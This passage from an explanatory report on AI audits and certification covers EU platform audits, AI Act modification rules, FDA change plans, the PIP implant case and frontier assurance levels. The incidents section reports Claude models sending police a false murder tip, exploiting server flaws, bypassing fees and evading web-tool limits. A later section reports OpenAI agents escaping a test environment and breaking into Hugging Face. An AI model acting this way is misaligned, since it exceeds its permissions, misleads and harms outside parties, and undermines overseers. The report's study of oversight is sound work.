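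The scope is also much wider than in New York. The auditors check whether the company handles reports of illegal content properly, explains how its recommendation system works, protects minors and gives researchers access to data. They also check whether it has assessed and reduced "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to fundamental rights. The audit also covers any commitments the company has made under official codes of conduct, which have included the code on disinformation since July 2025.

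For each duty, the auditors reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails them all, and readers have to check the separate conclusions to tell them apart. If the opinion is not positive, the company has a month to set out how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation, but must give reasons and describe what it will do instead. It has to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

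Companies published the first reports in late 2024, and many of the overall opinions were negative. This is some evidence that auditors are willing to criticise the companies that pay them. But some auditors gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating. They may have had good reasons not to anticipate a regulator's decision, but as a result readers learn least about the duties most in dispute.

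A negative audit opinion carries no fine. The Commission can use it as evidence but has to build its own case. In December 2025, two years after opening formal proceedings against X, the Commission fined the company €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, the poor state of its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, before the first audit reports came out, that traditional audit firms would bring their own habits to the work. They thought standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines could displace the more searching methods that academics had developed for testing algorithms. The rules add to this risk because the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can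 challenge those benchmarks, but it is quicker to check whether the platform followed them.

Platforms complain that the same rules are vague. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and a company can't know in advance which measures its auditor will accept. It may get a negative opinion for a judgement that another auditor would have accepted.

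Both complaints result from missing criteria, as with the ranking tool's 5-point limit. New York's audit avoids this problem because it requires little more than a calculation. Its ratios are easy to compare, unlike DSA opinions, but they cover much less. For a hiring tool, the city's approach is the better starting point if someone else decides who is covered and the auditor counts actual shortlists.

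### Incidents that nobody notices

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby. It left the name and contact fields empty.

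The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to the company's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

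The tip was one of several cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its web tool. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of the company's models had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public US State Department form, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them.

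Anthropic had full records of what its models did, which is more than most employers have for their hiring tools, but it had difficulty finding the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Staff came across the set only in August, while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR.

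The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic regards the false tip and the other cases it reported in October as less severe, and a search for break-ins could easily miss a politely worded form.

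Anthropic has since built a tool that detects and blocks such behaviour, and in the company's tests it blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew those cases when it built the tool, so the result does not show how well the tool finds unfamiliar ones.

The EU's reporting deadlines did not govern the Philadelphia case because they apply to high-risk systems on the EU market, and this was a test of a general-purpose model on an American website. A tip that no investigator read would also hardly be a serious incident under the AI Act. The United States had no comparable deadline at the time. The White House responded by requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*), but it named no penalties in its statement.

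Even if the EU's 15-day limit had applied, the 81 days might not have violated it. The limit starts when a company becomes aware of the problem, so a company that discovered such a tip on 22 September could report it on 7 October and be on time. If a company never searched its logs, the limit would never start. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, but the Act doesn't specify how often anyone has to check.

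Requiring providers to review logs at fixed intervals would close much of this gap. If the provider of the ranking tool had to check its customers' figures every 30 days and report any serious incident within 15 days of finding it, the authority would learn of any fault visible in the figures within about 45 days after it first appeared there. The provider should also have to disclose what it searched for and how many records it checked, since "no incidents found" means little without that information.

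## How can a system that keeps changing be certified over its life?

Log reviews help providers and authorities, but a supermarket chain choosing between two ranking tools can't see either provider's logs. It may ask for a certificate instead. An assessor who issues one in January has examined the January version, and the provider may have changed the tool five times by June. How far the chain can still rely on the certificate depends on what the assessor examined and which changes require a new assessment.

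### Product, management system or person

Outside bodies certify products, management systems and people, and sellers often blur the difference.

| Certified | What the assessor examines | What a buyer of the ranking tool still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One version of the tool, against requirements for such tools | How the next version behaves |
| Management system | How the company plans, tests, releases and corrects its AI | Whether this tool passed a good test |
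| Person | Someone's knowledge and skill, for example in auditing AI | Whether that person had the time and authority to use them |

Certifiers also follow different standards depending on what they certify: ISO/IEC 17065 for products, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems and ISO/IEC 17024 for people. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* outlines a European technical report on how ISO/IEC 17065 could apply to high-risk AI.

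The best-known AI certificate is for management systems. Companies earn it by meeting ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The Estonian standards body calls it the first international standard of its kind (EVS, *ISO/IEC 42001*). A company that follows the standard adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls, and the company may leave one out if it records why.

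A certifier first reviews the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full recertification audit before it expires. The cloud company AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, for four services including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later "with no findings".

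ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, came later, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), this is a new certification market, so the certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria. AWS had its certificate by then. That doesn't make the certificate a poor one, but buyers should ask which rules the certifier followed.

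A certified company can still release a faulty tool. An audit of the provider's procedures would not have revealed the ranking tool's fault with foreign diplomas, for example, and the auditor might not have looked at that tool at all. If a company has 40 AI products and the auditor examines the files of five, each product has a one in eight chance of being included.

DQS, a company that sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, acknowledges that the certificate does not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. The Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, and the Commission accepted a different standard, EN 18286, for the provider's quality management.

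There seems to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The usual source for such figures is the yearly ISO Survey, but Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among its 16 standards. It lists 1,474,118 certificates for general quality management (ISO 9001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Nobody could issue certificates under the AI Act when Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote its guide to conformity assessment, because no notified body existed.

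### How long an EU certificate lasts

Under the AI Act, a notified body issues each certificate for a particular system. Hiring tools don't need one, but a face recognition system might. The European Commission's *Article 44* sets out the rules for certificates, and its *Annex VII* covers changes and audits.

1. The notified body approves the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and issues a certificate. It lasts up to four years for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and up to five for AI in products under EU safety law.
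2. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or its purpose. The notified body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.
3. The notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.
4. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the provider gets a deadline to fix it. If it fails to do so, the notified body restricts, suspends or withdraws the certificate, depending on how serious the problem is. It must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.
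5. The provider can apply to extend the certificate, each time for up to the original maximum, but only after a re-assessment.

Annex VII of the AI Act doesn't specify how often the periodic audits take place. AESIA points out that the rules for medical devices are firmer, requiring notified bodies to audit the manufacturer every year, make unannounced visits, and recertify the product every five years. The 2026 amendments, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, extend the Act's quality management checks, including these audits, to AI in products under EU safety law.

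The provider of the ranking tool signs its own declaration of conformity, which has no expiry date. The provider still has to monitor the tool in use, but the Act requires a second conformity assessment only if somebody substantially modifies the tool, no matter how much the applicants and jobs change. Whether the tool must be reassessed therefore depends on what counts as a substantial modification.

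### Which updates are substantial?

Article 3(23), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment, even if only the current customer keeps using it.

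The European Commission's *Recital 128* covers changes that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This makes it slightly stricter than the article. A provider can't know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the result. Under the article's wording, a provider that skipped the test could argue that it knew of no effect. The recital leaves less room for this excuse, but it isn't binding.

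The idea of a substantial change comes from EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law helps interpret it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) condenses the guide's test into a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, brings a new danger or makes a known one worse, so that the product needs extra safeguards. The provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This works well for a lift with a new door, but it is much harder to tell which aspects of a language model a change hasn't affected.

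Planned changes do not require reassessment. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented are not substantial modifications. Recital 128 describes such systems as adapting automatically. A tool that engineers retrain every three months does not adapt automatically, but the retraining can still avoid reassessment because the general definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned in the first assessment.

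Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment, as Schnurr points out. For a hiring tool, nobody outside the company approves the plan in advance. A provider could write that it "may replace the language model with a comparable one" and later present every replacement as planned. An authority could reject such a vague plan, but only after examining the file. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

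### What a change plan permits in American medicine

Since a 2022 change in US law, the maker of a medical device can include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put the device on sale. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for an AI device should describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

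FDA staff explained in a webinar what a predetermined change control plan should contain (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*). The maker should list only a few specific changes that it can verify, and set the pass marks beforehand. It should keep the test data separate from the training data. It also has to assess how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use.

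Their example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient who has received an imaging drug. The plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as the system's sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software, which now processes images 20% faster and performs as well as before. The maker can release this version and just record the change. It then wants to release a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, so the maker has to submit a new application.

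The device is invented, but Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main routes to market. Makers can't easily expand a plan later because most changes to it need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. This seems better than the EU's arrangement for hiring tools because someone other than the seller decides how much change is acceptable.

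### Retraining within planned limits

Suppose the ranking tool includes a scoring component that the provider retrains every three months. Its technical documentation contains a plan modelled on the FDA's:

- The new data are the past year's applications for the same kinds of shop jobs.
- The tool must find at least 78% of suitable women and 78% of suitable men in a test set that the engineers never see.
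- In the paired test, the shortlisting rates for local and foreign diplomas may differ by at most 5 percentage points.
- If a version fails, the old one stays in use.

The spring version identifies 81% of suitable women and 80% of suitable men, with a diploma gap of 3 points. The old assessment remains valid, and the provider records the results, updates the documentation and tells its customers what has changed. The supermarket chain only needs to continue its usual monitoring.

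If the diploma gap were 8 points, the provider would have to hold the version back. A new conformity assessment wouldn't change that, because repeating the procedure doesn't make a version that discriminates unlawfully acceptable.

The limits are reliable only if the test set is large. In a test on 100 suitable women, a version that finds 80% of such women in the long run would fall below the 78% limit by chance about one time in four, and one that had slipped to 74% would still pass about one time in five. With 1,000 women, the first version would fail about one time in 20 and the second would almost never pass.

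The plan should also set its limits relative to the version the provider originally assessed. If it instead allowed each version to be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, the hit rate could fall from 80% to 68% in six updates without any update failing a test.

In one of Schnurr's variants, the customer's HR department retrains the tool. In another, it adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the provider's settings page. If the provider tested the range of settings it offers, the old assessment should cover them. If the customer makes changes that the provider didn't plan for and that affect compliance, the customer becomes the provider of the modified tool, with all of a provider's duties.

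### The supplier replaces the language model

The company that supplies the underlying language model now announces that it will switch off the current version in three months. The new version scores higher on public benchmarks. Schnurr leaves open whether such a replacement is substantial, because that depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

The safest course is to treat replacing the language model as a substantial change unless the plan named this kind of replacement and set tests broad enough to catch a change in behaviour. The model does most of the CV reading, so replacing it could affect the scores, the reasons that recruiters see and the tool's response to unusual careers. The replacement is closer to the change of software architecture mentioned in the recital than to routine maintenance.

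The provider should run the old and new models on the same files and look at the people whose results change, because two models with the same average can select different people. Suppose each model finds 80 of 100 suitable applicants, but only 68 people are on both lists. The new model then misses 12 people the old one found and finds 12 others instead. If nine of the 12 people it now misses have had a career break, the provider has a new problem that can't be seen in the overall figure.

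The provider of the ranking tool has to do this work, because it sells the tool under its own name. It seems strained to argue that a supplier who replaces a model without warning has modified the high-risk system and become its provider, because the tool's provider chose to build on a service that another company can change. But the supplier does have to help. The 2026 amendments expressly add suppliers of AI models to those who must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models.

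Schnurr notes that the Act includes little about how companies along the supply chain should notify each other of changes. The provider should therefore put a notice period in its contract, and three months may be too short. If the new model fails the tests after the old one is no longer available, the provider has nothing it can lawfully offer, and recruiters will have to read the CVs themselves.

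### From hiring to dismissals

The chain then decides to close ten shops and uses the tool to score the employees, so that it can dismiss those with the lowest scores. It also gives the tool attendance records and performance reviews, which the tool has never processed before.

The old assessment doesn't cover this. Recruitment and dismissal are separate entries in the employment section of the Act's list, and Schnurr argues that a shift from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial. In his very similar example, a retailer starts using its hiring software to assess staff for promotion. The provider tested whether the tool finds suitable applicants, but those tests are no evidence that it can identify which bakers the chain should keep. Losing a job is also usually worse than missing an interview.

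The chain becomes the provider of the modified tool and must complete all of a provider's steps before using it, from the risk file to registration. The software company is no longer the provider of that system, but under the amended Article 25 it must cooperate with the chain, which includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, but that exception hardly fits a hiring tool, which is already high-risk.

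If the chain only uploaded its employees' CVs without altering the software, its lawyers might argue that it had not changed the system. Recital 128 weakens this argument because it treats a system as new when its intended purpose changes. Even if the argument succeeded, the chain would be breaking its duty to follow the provider's instructions. Either way, the sensible decision is not to use the tool for dismissals.

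Smaller extensions are harder to judge. If the provider assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs and the chain starts using it to hire accountants, the purpose is still recruitment. Schnurr wants guidance on how much a purpose can expand within one listed use before the change becomes substantial. In the meantime, the provider's instructions could list the jobs for which it has tested the tool, so the chain would at least know which jobs the evidence covers.

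### Fixed terms, triggers or continuous checks?

A certificate with a fixed term is easy to understand and gives the provider predictable costs. But if the provider updates a tool every three months, by the end of a four-year term customers are using a version that has changed 16 times since it was certified. Assessment can also be too slow to keep up with updates. AESIA reports that medical device assessments in Spain have taken 6 to 12 months on average, and more recently up to 18. If a provider of face recognition software waited that long, it could receive a certificate for a version it no longer sells.

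Fully reassessing a system after every update would be too expensive. At the Commission's 2021 estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 per verification, checking monthly updates would cost €36,000 to €90,000 a year for a system worth about €170,000. It could also do harm, because a provider that had to repeat the whole procedure to repair its file reader might leave the diploma fault in place for longer.

Reassessing a system only after a substantial change avoids much of this cost, and Schnurr favours keeping routine updates outside the regime. That position suits companies that update their products constantly, and he wrote his paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input. The concern that reassessment discourages improvements is still a good argument for his position. However, the provider usually decides whether its own change was substantial,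 and it has an incentive to decide that it wasn't.

Some changes also never trigger a new assessment. When applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, a hiring tool's inputs change without anyone modifying the tool. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second then receives scores in a different range from the one its maker tested, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

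Continuous certification would run tests on every version and keep the certificate valid only while the results stay within limits. This suits frequent updates, and a computer can repeat the paired diploma test cheaply overnight. But engineers will gradually tune a tool to any test that stays the same, so the certifier has to keep the test files secret and replace them. If two recruiters each judge 1,000 new applications at three minutes apiece, replacing the files takes 100 hours of their time. Buyers who see a passing result on a website may also assume that the tool is free of faults that nobody thought to test for.

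There is little direct evidence on which approach catches more faults. As a backstop, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to the burden. The extra work seems justified for hiring tools, since their declarations never expire. The provider could test every version automatically against fixed limits, reassess after any unplanned change that might affect compliance, and repeat the whole assessment with fresh applications every two years even if nothing has changed. The AI Act doesn't require this last step, but an employer could put it in the contract.

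## Can the auditors be relied on?

A contract that calls for a fresh assessment every two years helps the supermarket chain only if the assessor would find a serious fault and report it. The assessor needs independence, access and competence, and the findings must have consequences. The ranking tool's fault with foreign diplomas illustrates what can go wrong when any of these is missing. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may describe the 19-point gap as minor. An auditor who gets only the quality manual will never see the gap. One who knows little about testing may try ten pairs of CVs, find two that differ and put the difference down to chance. And if the provider can ignore a damning report and go on selling the tool, the finding changes nothing. Auditors must also face consequences for careless work, because a careless report is cheaper to produce than a careful one.

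### Who pays, and what can they see?

| | Internal audit | Contracted audit | Adversarial outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The company's own staff | A firm that the company hires | Journalists, academics or campaigners, without the company's consent |
| Who pays | The company, through salaries | The company, through a fee | Newspapers, universities or foundations |
| What they usually see | Almost everything, including unreleased versions | Whatever the contract allows | What any customer or applicant can see |
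| Main weakness | Managers can overrule them | The client can choose a milder firm next time | They can rarely establish the cause of a fault |

New York's bias audits, the EU's platform audits and most certification are contracted audits. A client's power over its auditor grows with its share of the auditor's income. An auditor with 50 clients paying equal fees loses 2% of its income if it offends one and that client leaves, while an auditor with two loses half. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients.

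Adversarial auditors don't depend on the company they audit, but they have their own interests, since a dramatic finding helps a newspaper or a campaign more than a reassuring one. If they publish their test files and method, others can repeat the work. They are the only auditors who will examine a tool whose maker never wanted an audit.

### What each kind of access can prove

Auditors with query-only access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Deeper access might include the model's internals, the training data, or the company's staff and records.

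| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The tool shortlists fewer people with foreign diplomas in these 200 pairs of CVs | The tool has no other fault of this kind |
| Model internals | The score drops because the model reacts to certain words | Recruiters use the score as the provider intended |
| Training data | Few of the training CVs had foreign diplomas, and none of the test CVs were among them | The finished tool treats foreign diplomas fairly |
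| Staff and records | The provider set its 5-point limit before it saw the results | The limit was strict enough |

Queries are much better at proving that a tool has a fault than at proving that it has none. If an auditor submits 3,000 randomly chosen CVs and the tool misreads none, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate on such CVs is below about 0.1% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). But if the tool fails only on a certificate that appears in one CV in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has only about a 26% chance of including that certificate. Someone with access to the file reader's list of certificates might spot the gap in an afternoon.

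An auditor with query access also has to trust that the provider's test account runs the same version customers use. For general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safety guardrails, because auditors can't otherwise see how bad things could get if the guardrails fail.

Even an auditor with full access to a large model's internals has to run tests, because researchers can't yet explain everything such a model does from its internal calculations.

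### The certifier that missed the wrong gel

The German firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), recounted the history in a judgment. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, it also certified the design of the implants, which specified Nusil-brand gel. But PIP had been using another gel since October 2002. Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered this in March 2010. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

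TÜV Rheinland points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive documents about the declared gel and hid everything about the undeclared one. The firm argues that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the finished implants. The criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud.

However, PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits from November 2004 onwards, so they could have compared gel purchases with the number of implants made. TÜV argued in court that this comparison was complicated because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and held stocks. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. Old stocks might explain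 a few months without orders, but the auditors should have asked about a whole year without any.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, and her case reached the EU's highest court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court added that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

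French courts, by contrast, ruled against TÜV. In 2018, the Cour de cassation overturned a decision that had cleared the firm, because it had not reviewed PIP's raw-material records, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each, which comes to about €40 million.

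The Cour de cassation partly quashed that judgment in May 2023. TÜV emphasised that the case would go back to a lower court in Lyon, while the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the judges had confirmed the firm's liability for good. The Cour de cassation's ruling partly supports both accounts. The judges agreed that the missing gel was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But the appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. In 2024, the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable for inspections it should have made, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

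The check that TÜV missed has an equivalent in software. If the ranking tool's provider claims to have run 5,000 test CVs through a rented language model, the supplier's invoice should include at least 5,000 requests. An invoice for 200 would be as clear a warning as a year without gel purchases, and the auditor could notice it without understanding the model.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

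Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, often let outside evaluators test their models, but mostly on the developers' terms. In their January 2026 review, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send queries to the models, and that one-off model tests were far more common than examinations of how companies manage risk. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can trust an audit's conclusions.

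| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more |
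| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and they gave 2027 as an optimistic estimate for both.

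At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, much as TÜV did with PIP's documents. Audits at the lower two levels can reveal mistakes but are unlikely to reveal fraud. At the higher levels, auditors would compare a company's use of computing power with the training runs it has declared, to see whether any are missing. This check is similar to the gel comparison but technically much harder.

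The proposal's best argument is for auditing the whole company rather than single products. An auditor who checks only the public chatbot could find good safeguards and miss an internal version that has wider permissions and lacks those safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An audit limited to released products would not have covered that test.

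The levels don't measure how safe a company is, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible. Customers may still read "AAL-2" as a safety grade. There is also little experience to judge the scheme by. Some of its many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits. The co-authors admit that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

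### Does any law require an independent audit?

Illinois passed the first American law that does, in July 2026. Rules elsewhere ask for less.

| Rules | Outside tests of models | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes for the riskiest models, with exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Optional, but large developers must describe any | No |
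| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Optional, with similar disclosure | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Optional, with similar disclosure | Yes, every year |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. They can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. They must also make somebody responsible for "risk assurance", but this is mainly an internal job. It is one of four roles examined in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

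*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and other groups complained to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. But the Commission has the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so it mostly needs staff and the will to use them.

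California's law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, as Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains. A developer that used no third-party evaluators need only say so. New York's amended act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier drafts in both states required audits, but legislators removed the requirement.

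The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier safety and gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

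The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which companies have to demonstrate that their safety processes work as intended. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows a safety framework the developer wrote itself. The auditor can confirm that the company kept to its own limits but has no legal standard for deciding whether those limits were sensible, as with the ranking tool's 5-point limit. The EU code has nearly the opposite gap, because outsiders test the model but don't audit how the company makes its decisions.

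The Illinois rules have other weaknesses. The audit provisions contain no accreditation scheme and no limit on how long one auditor may serve. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, receives a redacted report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in fines than a thorough audit would have cost, though it would be openly breaking the law.

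### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit METR to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

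OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of the violations.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety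 monitors into the company.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something confidential. But the dispute may make future audits less reliable whoever is right, because employees who don't know which remarks could get them fired will tell auditors less.

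Part of the remedy is to agree in writing, before the audit begins, who may share what with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also recommend independent mediation of disputes over access, and a company could use the same process for disputes over disclosures before it disciplines anyone. The Illinois law bans retaliation against safety staff who disclose violations of the Act, but it might not protect an employee who discusses a near miss that broke no rule.

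### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model without its safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another.

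Other industries have ways to protect secrets that outsiders need to examine. Before a merger, buyers often examine a rival's secrets through a "clean team", whose members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers and face penalties for leaks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations on secure hardware that protects both the model and the tests, but only with small systems that were not in production.

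Security rules can also hinder an audit. In Illinois, a developer may restrict auditors from taking notes or copying documents, partly to protect trade secrets. An auditor without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding months later. A better arrangement would let auditors keep full notes in a locked room at the company, with copies sealed for the regulator.

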